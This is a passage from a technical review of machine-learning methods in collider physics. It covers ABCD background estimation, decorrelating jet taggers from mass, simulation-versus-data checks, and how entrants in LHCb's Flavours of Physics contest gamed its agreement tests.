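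Nonclosure in the data was close to nonclosure in the simulation throughout. CMS turned the remaining differences into an uncertainty of 3 to 15 percent, depending on the category of events. For top squarks between 300 and 450 GeV, the new search should be able to exclude production rates about half as large as the old one could. The prediction for A still relies on simulation for one assumption, that nonclosure changes as slowly between the tested regions and A as it does in simulated events. This is a much weaker assumption than trusting the simulated number of events, but no real data test it directly.

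### Signal in the control regions

The formula also fails if signal leaks into B or C. The prediction for A rises, and part of the signal in A then passes for background. Physicists usually check that signal is rare compared with background in each control region. Kasieczka and colleagues show that this is not enough. If δ is the ratio of signal to background in a region, the leak is harmless only if

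(δ_B + δ_C − δ_D) / δ_A

is much smaller than 1. The signal has to be rare in the control regions relative to its share in the signal region, which may itself be small.

In their example, a signal region has about 1,000 background events and a signal a tenth as large. The p-value, the chance of so large an excess from background alone, is 0.0015, or about 3 sigma. If region B contains 4 percent signal that nobody has allowed for, the predicted background rises by about 40 events and the p-value becomes 0.03. With 6 percent it becomes 0.1, too weak an excess to be of interest. Adding a 5 percent uncertainty for the possible leak of signal into region B raises the p-value from 0.03 to 0.16. Because this kind of error overestimates the background, it can hide a real signal but does not produce false discoveries.

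*Dark sector searches with the CMS experiment* (2024) describes CMS's remedy. Physicists fit all four regions at once and treat the amount of signal as a fourth unknown, alongside the background's N, p and q. This requires a model of how the signal spreads over the regions, so the background estimate depends on a particular signal hypothesis. Because the four counts now determine four unknowns, the fit can no longer test whether the two variables are independent. An extended version of the method estimates their correlation by adding regions between the control regions and the signal region.

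### Control regions defined by the classifier

Physicists can define control regions by kinematic quantities, such as momenta and masses, or by the classifier's output. *Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties* (He, Krause and Wang, 2025) compares the two approaches on simulated events from a public challenge. The task was to measure how often Higgs bosons decay into two tau leptons, as a multiple of the predicted rate. The network gives each event four probabilities, one for the Higgs boson and one for each of three backgrounds: Z bosons, pairs of top quarks, and pairs of W or Z bosons (dibosons).

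The main version of the analysis required events in one control region to have a high top-quark probability and events in another to have a high diboson probability. In the alternative version, He and colleagues replaced these requirements with kinematic ones. The top-quark region was still 80 percent pure, but only 31 percent of events in the diboson region were dibosons, and Z bosons outnumbered them almost two to one. By comparison, a retrained variant of the classifier gave a top-quark region that was 88 percent pure and a diboson region that was 52 percent pure.

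He and colleagues then simulated 50,000 experiments with each version and, for each experiment, calculated an interval that should contain the true Higgs rate 68.3 percent of the time. With the classifier's regions, the intervals averaged 0.634 wide and contained the true rate in 67.0 percent of experiments. With the kinematic regions, they averaged 0.682 wide and contained it in 65.2 percent. Random error in these percentages is only about 0.2 points, so both versions fall slightly short of the target. The kinematic version falls further short even though its intervals are wider.

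The classifier's regions did better in this comparison, but the comparison did not test their main risk, which is that real events may meet the requirement on the network's output at a different rate than simulated ones. He and colleagues drew the artificial experiments and the predictions from the same simulation, varying only six uncertain quantities, such as energy scales. If real top-quark events met the requirement 5 percent less often than simulated ones, the control region would contain 5 percent fewer of them, and the fit would wrongly lower the top-quark background everywhere. A kinematic control region avoids that error, but in this study using one made the interval about 8 percent wider and slightly less reliable.

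### False alarms in searches for unspecified anomalies

Some searches do not specify the signal. CMS and ATLAS have looked for a heavy particle of unknown type that decays into two unusual jets. The combined mass of two ordinary jets has a smoothly falling distribution, and the particle would add a bump at its mass. Most of the experiments' methods train a classifier, using Classification Without Labels, to distinguish real events in a window of masses from a sample that represents background. Physicists keep the highest-scoring events and look for a bump in their mass distribution. The masses on either side of the window serve as control regions, because a smooth curve fitted to the counts there predicts the background count inside.

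The network trains on the same data that physicists are searching, so they cannot measure its error rates in advance as they do for a b-jet tagger. If the data contain no signal, the network learns accidental differences. If it can infer the combined mass from its inputs, it may score background events from inside the window higher and create a bump even without a signal.

False alarms are easy to produce. In 2020, more than a dozen teams took part in the LHC Olympics, a contest to find hidden signals in simulated data. Many groups reported a signal in a dataset that contained none, according to CERN's *Machine learning ushers in a new paradigm for particle searches*. These groups disagreed about what the signal was, whereas several teams had come close to the right mass in a dataset with a real signal.

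*Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) reviews three ways to test whether a search produces false alarms. In each, physicists run the entire procedure, including training, on data that should contain no signal.

Physicists can test the search on simulated background, but each simulated event must count as exactly one event. Physicists often give simulated events fractional weights, and ten thousand events with a weight of 0.01 have less random noise than 100 real ones, so a network would learn from them more easily. A simulation may also lack the rare detector effects that would mislead the network in real data. If the search already uses simulation to represent the background, testing it on the same simulation proves little.

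Real control data include those detector effects. Both experiments used pairs of jets that are far apart in rapidity, a measure of direction relative to the beam. Ordinary jets are often this far apart, but the two jets from a heavy particle's decay tend to be closer together.

One objection to this test is that it assumes the control region contains no signal, while the search claims to assume nothing about the signal. A new particle that decays into three or more jets could produce widely separated pairs, and if the network found them, physicists could mistake a discovery for a false alarm. Amram and colleagues accept the objection but reply that any search might have some other new physics in its control region, though a search with broad sensitivity is more likely to notice it. They advise physicists to investigate an excess in control data before blaming the method. New physics in the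 control data could hide a bias only if it happened to cancel it. It is more likely to make physicists reject or over-correct a sound method. A more practical limitation is that control events differ from those in the signal region, so a bias may appear in one region and not the other.

The third option is to generate artificial data. *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) trained a generative network on a small random fraction of the events in its signal region. Earlier searches had ruled out a large signal, and a small one would be too diluted in such a fraction for the network to learn it. ATLAS could then generate any number of full-sized background samples. To test the method, ATLAS added enough artificial signal to its control data to cause a 3-sigma excess. Samples generated from a fraction of that mixture showed no excess. But generated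 data tend to be smoother than real data, so if the search itself uses a generative network to model the background, as one of the two ATLAS methods does, the artificial data may be unrealistically easy for that network to model.

ATLAS used all three tests. It accepted a mass window only if the median and spread of the significances were both below one sigma in every test. Seven of the eight windows passed. The lowest-mass window failed because the masses of the individual jets are related to the combined mass differently there. Amram and colleagues report that this bias was clearer in the generated samples than in the other tests. In the remaining windows, ATLAS subtracted the average false excess in the generated samples, which was at most 0.5 sigma, from the significance in real data.

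These tests can reveal a sizable average bias, but ATLAS generated only ten samples. A sound method should give a 3-sigma false alarm about once in 740 tries, and ten samples are too few to check whether this method gives them more often. In the real data, ATLAS found no excess above 1.3 sigma, but it found a deficit of almost 3 sigma in the lowest accepted window. The test samples had shown no such deficit. If it was not chance, the method predicts too much background in that window and could miss a signal there.

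Vami (2026) reports in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that CMS ran five methods on its own data and the largest excess was 2.9 sigma. A method that never finds anything would pass every test for false alarms, so CMS also checked that its approach could find something real. It treated top quarks as the unknown signal and trained a network without labels on data in which they made up less than 1 percent of events. The network detected them with a significance of more than 10 sigma, by a naive estimate that Vami gives. Pairs of top quarks do not form a bump in the combined mass, so CMS had to change the training and the final count for this test. Amram and colleagues note that the test confirms that the basic idea works on real collisions but does not validate every step of the actual search.

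## Removing a classifier's dependence on a sensitive variable

Physicists can predict the background under a bump from neighboring masses only if the classifier's mistag rate is constant or changes smoothly with mass. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, and a good classifier tends to let through the most background at the masses where the signal is expected.

Suppose a sample contains 12,000 background jets with masses between 60 and 80 GeV, 10,000 between 80 and 100, and 8,000 between 100 and 120. A tagger with a mistag rate of 1 percent at every mass leaves 120, 100 and 80 jets. The average of the two outer counts, 100, correctly predicts the middle count. Now suppose the signal has a mass of about 90 GeV and the tagger has learned to favor jets near that mass, so it accepts 2 percent of the background in the middle range and 1 percent elsewhere. That leaves 120, 200 and 80 jets. Physicists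 would again predict 100, find 200 and report a false 10-sigma excess. The tagger's overall mistag rate of 1.3 percent would not reveal this distortion, which physicists call mass sculpting.

Leaving the mass out of a classifier's inputs does not prevent its output from depending on the mass. In *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers*, Bradshaw, Mishra and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognize simulated jets from a 200 GeV particle that decays into two quarks. Its 11 inputs described how energy is spread within a jet, but not the jet's mass or momentum. The background jets that passed a strict threshold still had masses concentrated near 200 GeV. One reason is that a network can reconstruct the mass from other inputs, as one did in Chang and colleagues' experiment. A more basic reason is that any background jet that a good classifier mistakes for signal has to resemble signal.

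### Moving the threshold or reweighting the training sample

The simplest remedy is to let the threshold vary with mass. Dolen, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Thinking outside the ROCs*, proposed this for a quantity called τ₂₁, which is low when a jet's energy is concentrated along two directions. They named the method DDT, for "designing decorrelated taggers". For ordinary jets, the average τ₂₁ changes almost linearly, over a certain range, with

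ρ′ = log[m² / (p_T × 1 GeV)],

where m is the jet's mass and p_T its transverse momentum. Physicists measure the slope M of this line on background jets and replace τ₂₁ by

τ₂₁(DDT) = τ₂₁ − Mρ′.

A fixed threshold on the corrected quantity is the same as a threshold on τ₂₁ that moves with the mass.

Physicists can easily study the errors of a straight-line correction, but they do not always find one. Bradshaw and colleagues note that none exists for the corresponding quantities used to identify jets with three or four prongs.

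A more general version works for any score y. Kasieczka and Shih (2020), in *DisCo Fever*, describe it as subtracting the threshold that a chosen percentage P of background jets exceed at the same mass and momentum:

y′ = y − y_P(m, p_T).

If physicists then keep only the jets with y′ above zero, they keep P percent of the background at every mass. This holds only at that working point, and only if the background sample gives the right y_P.

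Another approach, called planing, weights the jets during training only. Physicists divide the jets into mass bins and give each jet a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of jets of the same class in its bin. If one bin holds 5,000 background jets and another holds 500, each jet in the second bin counts ten times as much. Weighting the signal jets the same way gives both classes a flat mass distribution, so mass alone no longer helps the network tell them apart.

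Kasieczka and Shih point out that planing does not guarantee independence. It makes all masses equally common but leaves the relationship between a jet's mass and its other properties unchanged. If background jets near 90 GeV are shaped more like signal jets, the network will still give them higher scores.

Bradshaw and colleagues also tested two less common methods. One transforms the inputs separately in each mass bin so that, for background jets, the inputs have the same spread in every bin and no linear correlation with each other. The other, uBoost, trains decision trees in sequence, giving extra weight to events in regions where the efficiency of the trees so far is too low.

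### Penalizing dependence during training

The remaining methods make independence part of what the network is trained to achieve. Shimmin, Sadowski and colleagues (2017), in *Decorrelated Jet Substructure Tagging using Adversarial Neural Networks*, adapted an idea that Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer had published the year before. They trained two networks together. The classifier scores jets as usual, while the adversary receives nothing but the score and tries to infer the jet's mass from it. The classifier's training minimizes

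L_tagger = L_classification − λ L_adversary,

where each L is a penalty for wrong answers. Because of the minus sign, the classifier does better when the adversary does worse. The constant λ sets how much this matters compared with telling signal from background.

In this study, the adversary had to predict which of ten mass bins a jet belonged to, with each bin containing a tenth of the background. If the score carries no information about the mass, the adversary can do no better than give each bin a probability of 10 percent. Shimmin and colleagues trained the adversary only on background jets, since only the background's mass distribution has to keep its shape.

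This kind of training is hard to get right. A classifier could receive a low penalty because its adversary is badly trained, even though the classifier's score still depends on the mass. Shimmin and colleagues therefore gave the adversary a head start of 100 updates and a learning rate a thousand times higher than the classifier's. Kasieczka and Shih add that the combined penalty has no lower limit, so without careful tuning the training can diverge and produce a meaningless result.

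Their alternative replaces the adversary with a formula. It uses distance correlation, or DisCo, a statistic that is zero only if two quantities are completely independent. Let X and Y be the mass and score of a randomly chosen background jet, let X′, Y′ and Y″ belong to other random jets, and let angle brackets stand for averages. Then

dCov²(X, Y) = ⟨|X − X′| |Y − Y′|⟩ + ⟨|X − X′|⟩⟨|Y − Y′|⟩ − 2⟨|X − X′| |Y − Y″|⟩.

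In words, the formula compares pairs of jets and tests whether the difference in their masses is related to the difference in their scores. Dividing by the same measure of each quantity with itself gives a number between 0 and 1:

dCorr²(X, Y) = dCov²(X, Y) / [dCov(X, X) dCov(Y, Y)].

Suppose background jets have masses of 80, 100 or 120 GeV, all equally common, and the tagger gives a score of 1 to those at 100 GeV and 0 to the rest. This is an extreme case of mass sculpting. The linear correlation between score and mass is zero, because scores are no higher at 120 GeV than at 80, but the squared distance correlation is 0.32.

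Training then minimizes L_classification + λ dCorr²(mass, score), with the second term calculated on background jets only. Physicists have to choose one extra number, λ, but don't have to train a second network. Kasieczka and Shih reproduced an ATLAS comparison of methods for finding W bosons, in which the adversary had given the best results. Their penalty matched the adversary, both for a network that took a short list of jet properties and for a more powerful one that took images of jets. Planing also did well on this task, but it offers only one compromise between accuracy and independence, while changing λ gives a range of them.

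CMS adopted an adversary for one of its standard taggers, DeepAK8, a network that uses the properties of up to 100 particles in a jet to identify top quarks and W, Z and Higgs bosons. *New jet tagging techniques at CMS* (Schwarz, 2020) describes how the ordinary version distorts the mass distribution of the jets it selects. In a second version, DeepAK8-MD, the adversary is another network that predicts the mass during training, and a penalty based on its accuracy discourages scores that are closely related to the mass. The jets this version selects have a smooth mass distribution.

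### What independence costs and when it pays

A classifier that may not use the mass has less information and makes more mistakes. A common measure of performance is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen signal jet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen background jet. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. Bradshaw and colleagues report these values for jets with two prongs:

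| Method | AUC without it | AUC with it | Training time with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDT (τ₂₁ only) | 0.747 | 0.687 | none |
| Planing (network) | 0.872 | 0.778 | 7 minutes |
| Transformed inputs (network) | 0.872 | 0.829 | 7 minutes |
| uBoost (decision trees) | 0.863 | 0.783 | 25 minutes |
| Adversary (network) | 0.872 | 0.807 | 14 hours |

The adversary reduces the AUC by 7 percent, but that understates the loss at a given working point. At a signal efficiency of 50 percent, the ordinary network lets through one background jet in 15. The adversarially trained network's rejection is 33 percent lower, so it lets through about one in 10, and about 50 percent more background jets reach the final sample.

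The AUC also does not measure sculpting. The transformed inputs give the best AUC of the methods that use many inputs, but they leave the most sculpting for two-pronged jets. Bradshaw and colleagues measured sculpting by a distance between the background's mass distributions before and after the selection, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For the ordinary network, it was around 0.5 at most working points. With DDT, uBoost or the adversary, it was about 0.1 at thresholds that let through one background jet in 10. At one in 100, uBoost and the adversary gave about 0.25, so these methods reduce the dependence on mass but do not remove it. Among them, the adversary sculpted least at strict thresholds. Planing sculpted only slightly more than the adversary and took about a hundredth of the training time.

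Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how well physicists know the background. Bradshaw and colleagues use the approximate formula

significance = S / √(B + σ²),

where S and B are the numbers of signal and background events that pass and σ is the uncertainty in the predicted background. Take 400 signal jets and 15,000 background jets, and the mistag rates of one in 15 and one in 10. Both networks keep 200 signal jets. The ordinary one keeps 1,000 background jets and the decorrelated one 1,500. If physicists knew both backgrounds exactly, the ordinary network would win by 6.3 sigma to 5.2.

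But suppose sculpting leaves the ordinary network's background uncertain by 10 percent, or 100 jets, while the sidebands determine the decorrelated network's background to 2 percent, or 30 jets. The ordinary network's significance then drops to 1.9 sigma, and the decorrelated network's drops only to 4.1 sigma. With these numbers, the decorrelated network has the higher significance whenever the uncertainty in the ordinary network's background exceeds about 3.7 percent.

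Shimmin and colleagues tested this with a full fit to the mass distribution, using 100 signal jets and 1,000 background jets. They fixed the shapes of the signal and background distributions and treated only the total amount of background as uncertain. The fit can determine that amount from jets with masses away from the signal if the selected background is spread over many masses, but not if the background has the same shape as the signal.

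With a background uncertainty of 5 percent, the two networks reached similar best significances, 5.05 sigma for the adversarially trained network and 4.97 for the ordinary one. With an uncertainty of 50 percent, the adversarially trained network reached 3.67 sigma and the ordinary one 2.82. The ordinary network's best result came with no threshold on its output, so using it to select events only made the search worse. Even τ₂₁ with a mass-dependent correction, a much weaker classifier, reached about 3.2 sigma.

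The adversarially trained network achieved its 3.67 sigma with a loose threshold that kept 82 percent of the signal and 48 percent of the background. At stricter thresholds, the background it kept also began to look like the signal. Shimmin and colleagues expect sculpting to do more harm in a real search, where the background's shape is also uncertain, than in their simple test.

Decorrelation also helps when physicists do not know the mass of the particle they are looking for, because an ordinary tagger works best near the mass it was trained on. Shimmin and colleagues trained a single network for a range of masses by giving it the hypothetical particle's mass as an extra input. The adversary also needed this input, because without it the scores were independent of jet mass on average over all the hypothetical masses, but not at each one.

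### Two independent scores for the ABCD method

Physicists used to look by trial and error for the two independent variables that the ABCD method needs. Kasieczka and colleagues showed in 2020 that training can produce them. In the simpler version of their method, ABCDisCo, one variable is an existing quantity such as the mass, and a DisCo penalty makes a network's score independent of it. In the other version, two networks f and g train together to minimize

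L_classification(f) + L_classification(g) + λ dCorr²(f, g).

Without the last term, both networks would become the same best classifier. If λ is too large, they become independent but can no longer recognize signal.

On simulated top quarks, one of the two networks learned the jet's mass, so adding the mass to its score hardly improved classification. The other was independent of the mass and responded more to whether the jet had three prongs. Together they rejected more background than a network paired with the mass, and less signal leaked into the control regions. Kasieczka and colleagues also recreated an ATLAS search for pairs of new particles that each decay into two jets. The signal leakage relative to the signal region was between 0.4 and 0.8 with the variables ATLAS had chosen by hand, when it should be far below 1. Replacing those variables with trained scores reduced the leakage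 markedly.

The background prediction can be inaccurate even when the distance correlation is near zero. In the earlier example, where the formula predicted 10 background events in A when there were 13, the distance correlation between passing one threshold and passing the other is only 0.011. The statistic averages over all background events, nearly all of which are in D, but the prediction error concerns only the few in A.

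CMS therefore added a penalty for the error itself in its search for top squarks. As *Machine learning method for enforcing variable independence in background estimation* explains, the extra term is

L_nonclosure = [(AD − BC) / (AD + BC)]²,

which is zero when the ABCD formula holds exactly. Event counts change in jumps, and training requires quantities that change smoothly, so an event near a threshold counts partly in the regions on both sides. CMS also varied the thresholds at random during training, to keep the formula from working at only one choice of boundaries.

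In simulated events, CMS compared networks trained with the DisCo penalty, the new penalty or both. Using both gave the most accurate predictions on average and the highest significance, and depended least on where physicists placed the boundaries.

Some trainings technically met these requirements but were still useless. When the penalties were too strong, background events gathered in the four corners of the plane formed by the two scores. The distance correlation was near zero and the formula held, but the scores barely separated signal from background. When CMS applied the DisCo penalty to background events alone, as Kasieczka and colleagues had done, most of the background ended up below 0.5 on both scores. The scores remained correlated for the few events above 0.5, which are the ones that matter for the signal region. Applying the penalty to signal events too prevented this.

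Finding a good balance by trying different values of λ took about 1,000 trainings. CMS then switched to a method that took about ten trainings, in which physicists set an upper limit for each penalty and the balance is adjusted automatically during training.

*Search for resonant production of lepton-enriched semivisible jets in proton-proton collisions* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) combines both uses of decorrelation. CMS looked for a heavy particle that decays into two jets of hypothetical dark particles, some of which escape undetected while others turn into ordinary particles. The heavy particle would cause a bump in the distribution of the transverse mass, a quantity calculated from the two jets and the missing momentum. CMS trained two scores to be independent of each other and of the transverse mass, so it could apply the ABCD formula separately in each mass bin.

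On simulated background, the distance correlation between the two scores was between 0.001 and 0.005. CMS then tested the formula on real events in which the two jets were too far apart in direction for much signal to be present. The predicted and observed totals differed by up to 15 percent, depending on the year and the type of event, and CMS included these differences as an uncertainty. The search found no excess. For one version of the theory, it ruled out particles with masses up to 4.7 TeV, given certain assumptions about how strongly they interact.

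*Search for neutral long-lived particles that decay into displaced jets* (2024) reports a similar result from ATLAS, which paired a network with an existing variable. The linear correlation between the two was only 0.04, but a validation region consistently contained about 5 percent more events than predicted. ATLAS, too, treated the difference as an uncertainty.

### Where the independence stops

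Training enforces independence only from the variable that physicists choose, and choosing one closely related to the variable they care about may not be good enough. Shimmin and colleagues trained the adversary to infer log(m/p_T) instead of the mass m. The resulting scores were independent of log(m/p_T) on average, but they distorted the mass distribution much more than before.

A classifier can remain partly dependent even on the chosen variable. In the main version of that study, the average score of background jets was the same at every mass, but the spread of scores varied with mass. The difference hardly shows at a loose threshold, but a strict threshold selects only the highest scores, which are more common at masses where the spread is larger.

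The independence is also specific to the background sample used in training, which is usually simulated and contains several processes in particular proportions. Suppose two backgrounds have 1,000 events each. Events from the first pass each of two thresholds 10 percent of the time, events from the second pass each 30 percent of the time, and the two scores are independent within each background. Together, the backgrounds put 100 events in region A, 300 each in B and C, and 1,300 in D, so the formula predicts 69 events in A instead of 100. A network can learn to compensate for this, but only for the mixture it was trained on. If one of the backgrounds is more common in real collisions than in the simulation, the dependence can return even if the simulation describes every event correctly.

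## Testing whether a classifier behaves alike on simulation and data

Simulations also describe some events incorrectly, and a classifier can learn to rely on these errors. The danger is greatest when physicists train on simulated signal and real background, as they often do when they look for a process nobody has observed. For example, if the simulated detector measures tracks slightly too well, a network can identify the signal by its precisely measured tracks. It would do very well on held-out events from the same two samples but much worse on real collisions, where the detector measures signal tracks no more precisely than background tracks.

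To test whether a classifier behaves alike on simulation and data, physicists compare its inputs and scores for simulated events with those for real events of the same kind. Some also train a second classifier to find differences they have missed.

### Comparing inputs

In *Measurements of Higgs boson production* (2022), CMS used neural networks to find Higgs bosons that decay into two tau leptons. Each network received 14 properties of an event, such as momenta, masses and the number of jets, along with the year of the data. Before applying the networks to real data, physicists compared the observed and predicted distributions of every property and of all 91 pairs of properties. The differences were generally within 5 to 10 percent, and the prediction already had uncertainties of typically 10 to 15 percent.

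Physicists check pairs of variables because a network can use the relationship between two variables even if neither is informative by itself. *Identifying the relevant dependencies of the neural network response* (Wunsch, Friese and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which two variables have the same average and spread in signal and background, but their correlation is +0.5 in signal and −0.5 in background. A histogram of either variable looks the same for both classes, but a network can separate the classes by whether the two variables tend to be high together. Physicists who checked one variable at a time would miss a difference of this kind between simulation and data.

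Simulation can also match data in every pair of quantities and still be wrong. Suppose three quantities can each be +1 or −1. All eight combinations are equally common in simulation, but only the four whose product is +1 occur in real events, also equally often. Every single quantity and every pair then has the same distribution in both samples, but half of the simulated events have combinations that never occur in real ones. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of inputs. A network with 600 inputs, which is not unusual for a modern tagger, has almost 180,000 pairs.

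Wunsch and colleagues suggest concentrating on the inputs that matter most. They use the derivatives of a trained network's output to rank its inputs and pairs of inputs by their influence. In a test with 30 inputs, only a few of the 495 features they ranked contributed much to the result.

### Comparing scores

It is easier to compare scores, since each event has only one. Physicists can sort the scores of equally large real and simulated samples into bins and calculate

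χ² = Σ (n_data − n_sim)² / (n_data + n_sim),

where n_data and n_sim are the numbers of events in a bin. If the two distributions are the same, each bin adds about 1 on average. A bin with 120 real and 80 simulated events adds 8, which is hard to explain by chance.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance needs no bins. If F(s) is the share of events with a score of at most s, the distance is

KS = max |F_sim(s) − F_data(s)|,

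the largest gap between the two shares at any score. If 30 percent of simulated events and 22 percent of real ones pass some threshold, the KS distance is at least 0.08.

A KS distance of 0.09 therefore means that the pass rates differ by at most 9 percentage points at any threshold. This bound is weak at strict thresholds, where few events pass. If 2 percent of simulated events pass and only 1 percent of real ones do, the difference is just 1 percentage point, but the simulated rate is wrong by a factor of two.

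With 10,000 events in each sample, chance alone produces a KS distance above 0.019 about one time in 20. Larger samples reveal smaller differences, and since no simulation is perfect, a large enough sample will always reveal one. Rogozhnikov (2016), in *Reweighting with Boosted Decision Trees*, argues that physicists should ask whether the classifier they use can exploit the difference between simulation and data, since they already know there is one.

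### Training a second classifier to find the difference

Rogozhnikov's method is to train another classifier of the same general type to distinguish real events from simulated ones, then test it on held-out events. An AUC near 0.5 means this classifier cannot tell the two apart.

Rogozhnikov tried this on a sample with 11 measured properties. The usual way to correct a simulation is to divide one or two properties into bins and weight the simulated events until the bins match the data. Correcting two of the 11 properties this way reduced the KS distance for one of them, the number of hits in part of the detector, from 0.248 to 0.010. But the distance increased for seven of the other nine properties, and the second classifier could still easily distinguish simulation from data.

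Rogozhnikov's alternative uses a sequence of small decision trees. Each tree finds the regions where simulated and real events disagree most. The method then reweights the simulated events in those regions, and the next tree repeats the process on the remaining disagreement. This reduced the KS distance to below 0.008 for all 11 properties.

An AUC near 0.5 needs some care to interpret. *Shower Shapes and Data-Driven Simulation Studies using a Highly Granular Crystal ECAL* (2026) first splits the real data at random into two halves and trains a classifier to tell them apart. That classifier's AUC shows what a perfect simulation would achieve with that amount of data. *Studies on R_K with Large Dilepton Invariant-Mass, Scalable Pythonic Fitting* (2024) warns against choosing the weights that give the lowest AUC, because that favors very large weights on a few isolated events.

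The AUC is also an average over all events. If 99 percent of simulated events were perfect and 1 percent were obviously wrong, the best possible AUC would be only 0.505. A strict threshold could still select mostly events from that 1 percent.

### The "Flavours of Physics" contest

In 2015, LHCb, a CERN experiment that mainly studies particles containing bottom and charm quarks, held a public contest that revealed a more serious weakness in these tests. Entrants had to recognize a tau lepton decaying into three muons, a decay that the established theory of particles practically forbids. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, 2020) describes the contest, which Ustyuzhanin helped organize. In three months, 673 teams submitted more than 10,000 entries for $15,000 in regular prizes.

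The contestants trained their classifiers on simulated signal and mostly real background, so an entry could do well in the contest by telling simulated events from real ones. One of the supplied properties, a measure of how much a track looks like a muon's, was known to be simulated poorly. LHCb had no real signal decays to test the entries on, so it chose a control decay that resembles the signal and is known to occur. In this decay, a particle called the D_s turns into a pion and a φ meson, which then turns into two muons. LHCb supplied both real and simulated examples of it. The KS distance between an entry's scores on the real examples and its scores on the simulated ones had to be below 0.09.

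The second condition was that scores should not depend on the mass of the decaying particle, since a classifier that prefers background near the tau's mass creates a false peak there. The organizers divided the events into mass ranges and calculated, for each range,

CvM = ∫ (F_all − F_range)² dF_all,

where F_all describes the scores of all events and F_range those in the range. This is a version of the Cramér–von Mises statistic. Averaged over the ranges, it had to be below 0.002.

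Entries that passed both tests were ranked by an AUC weighted towards thresholds that let through little background. Several of the top teams scored a perfect 1.0.

### How a useless classifier passed

The physicist Vicens Gaitan, who took part in the contest, explained in *Data Doping* (2016) how to win it. The real background events came from masses on either side of the tau's, because events at the tau's mass might have contained signal. So in the training data, any event with the tau's mass was signal. The supplied properties did not include the mass, but contestants could calculate it from the momenta and other measurements. A classifier that used one such calculated mass reached a weighted AUC of 0.9975.

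Decision trees did not find this shortcut by themselves, so contestants had to add it deliberately. Given the inputs to the mass formula but not the formula itself, the trees reached only 0.85, because the mass has a tiny effect on quantities that are already strongly related to each other.

Gaitan added the mass, used every available property including the badly simulated ones, and got a weighted AUC of 0.999992. This classifier failed both tests, with a KS distance of 0.2226 and a CvM value of 0.0848. Gaitan then replaced each score p by

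p′ = 0.99 × p⁵⁰⁰⁰ + 0.01 × (a random number).

The KS distance fell to 0.0088 and the CvM value to 0.0014, both within the limits. The weighted AUC stayed the same.

Raising scores to the power of 5,000 turns 0.9999 into 0.61, 0.999 into 0.007, and 0.99 into practically zero. This alone would not change the KS distance, which depends only on the order of the scores. But the control decays had scores well below 1, so their transformed scores were far smaller than the random part. Real and simulated control decays therefore both ended up with essentially random scores, which agreed. Simulated signal events had scores so close to 1 that they stayed at the top.

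The mass test failed for a similar reason. Most events now had random scores at every mass, so averaging diluted the dependence that remained near the tau's mass. In *"Flavours of Physics" challenge*, the organizers Likhomanenko, Chrząszcz and colleagues suggest using the worst mass range instead of the average, or a lower limit. They also report that the first- and third-place entries used the exponent trick.

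Gaitan called the result "useless for physics" because the classifier only exploited the gap in the background's mass distribution. In a real search, it would also give high scores to background events at the tau's mass, which are the ones it needs to reject.

### How a classifier can pass by accident

Gaitan's transformation was deliberate, but a classifier can pass the agreement test for bad reasons even if nobody means to cheat. Gilles Louppe and Tim Head demonstrated this with an artificial problem in *Classification with a control channel*. Each event has three properties:

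- X1 differs between simulated and real events because of errors in the simulation, but is the same for real signal and real background.
- X2 differs between signal and background, so a classifier ought to use it.
- X3 differs between the control sample and all other events, and says nothing about signal and background.

Louppe and Head grew 2,000 small decision trees at random. Of the trees with a KS distance below 0.09 on the control sample, they kept the one that best separated simulated signal from real background. It had an AUC of 0.986 and a KS distance of 0.0578. Because they had invented the problem, they could also generate real signal, which physicists in the contest could not. The tree's AUC on real signal was 0.910, so it ranked 9 percent of signal–background pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.4 percent when the signal was simulated.

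The control sample failed to expose the tree's use of X1, the simulation error, because the tree had also used X3 to treat events that looked like the control sample differently from the rest. For those events, it did not use X1 in a way that separated real from simulated events, so the two got similar scores. For all other events, it used X1 without this restriction. The control sample therefore tested a part of the tree that had little to do with how it classified signal.

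A contestant could do the same on purpose by training one classifier to recognize control decays, giving those random scores, and using any classifier for the rest. Louppe and Head's own entry, made outside the competition, topped the ranking for about a month. They point out in *Pitfalls of evaluating a classifier's performance in high energy physics applications* (2016) that the calculated mass in the contest separated both signal from background and training events from control decays, since a D_s is about 190 MeV heavier than a tau.

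Louppe and Head conclude that passing the test is no evidence that a classifier ignores simulation errors. That is right when a procedure selects among many classifiers by their test results, as in a contest with thousands of entries. Agreement still has some value for a single classifier that physicists trained without looking at the control sample, because a classifier that exploits simulation errors would pass only if it happened to treat control decays differently from signal decays. This is more likely when the inputs make control decays easy to identify. The organizers proposed comparing scores for simulated signal and simulated control decays, which could reveal this difference, but they doubted that any set of such checks could be made safe from manipulation.

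### Doping the training data and correcting the simulation

Gaitan also proposed an honest solution, which broke the contest's rules because it used the control decays for training. Gaitan left out the calculated mass and any inputs from which a classifier could easily reconstruct it, then added to the training sample a small number of simulated control decays labeled as background. A classifier that gives high scores to anything simulated misclassifies these events, so training discourages that behavior. Gaitan called this data doping, after the way manufacturers add impurities to semiconductors.

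The best result used 3,960 doping events. The weighted AUC fell to 0.9893, the KS distance was 0.087 and the CvM value was 0.0011. LHCb gave Gaitan one of two special $2,000 prizes for methods useful in physics. According to *Physics Prize Flavours of Physics Challange* (Chrząszcz, 2015), the jury thought doping might help in any analysis where differences between data and simulation cause problems.

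The KS distance of 0.087 is weaker evidence than it appears, because Gaitan used the same test to help choose the number of doping events and the classifier's complexity. Doping also assumes that the simulation has the same errors for signal as for control decays. A flexible enough classifier could learn that simulated events are background only when they look like control decays, which would bring back the problem with X3. Limiting the classifier's complexity makes this less likely but still possible.

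Louppe and Head recommend correcting the simulation before training. Physicists estimate, from the control decay, how much more common each kind of event is in data than in simulation:

r(x) = p_data,control(x) / p_sim,control(x).

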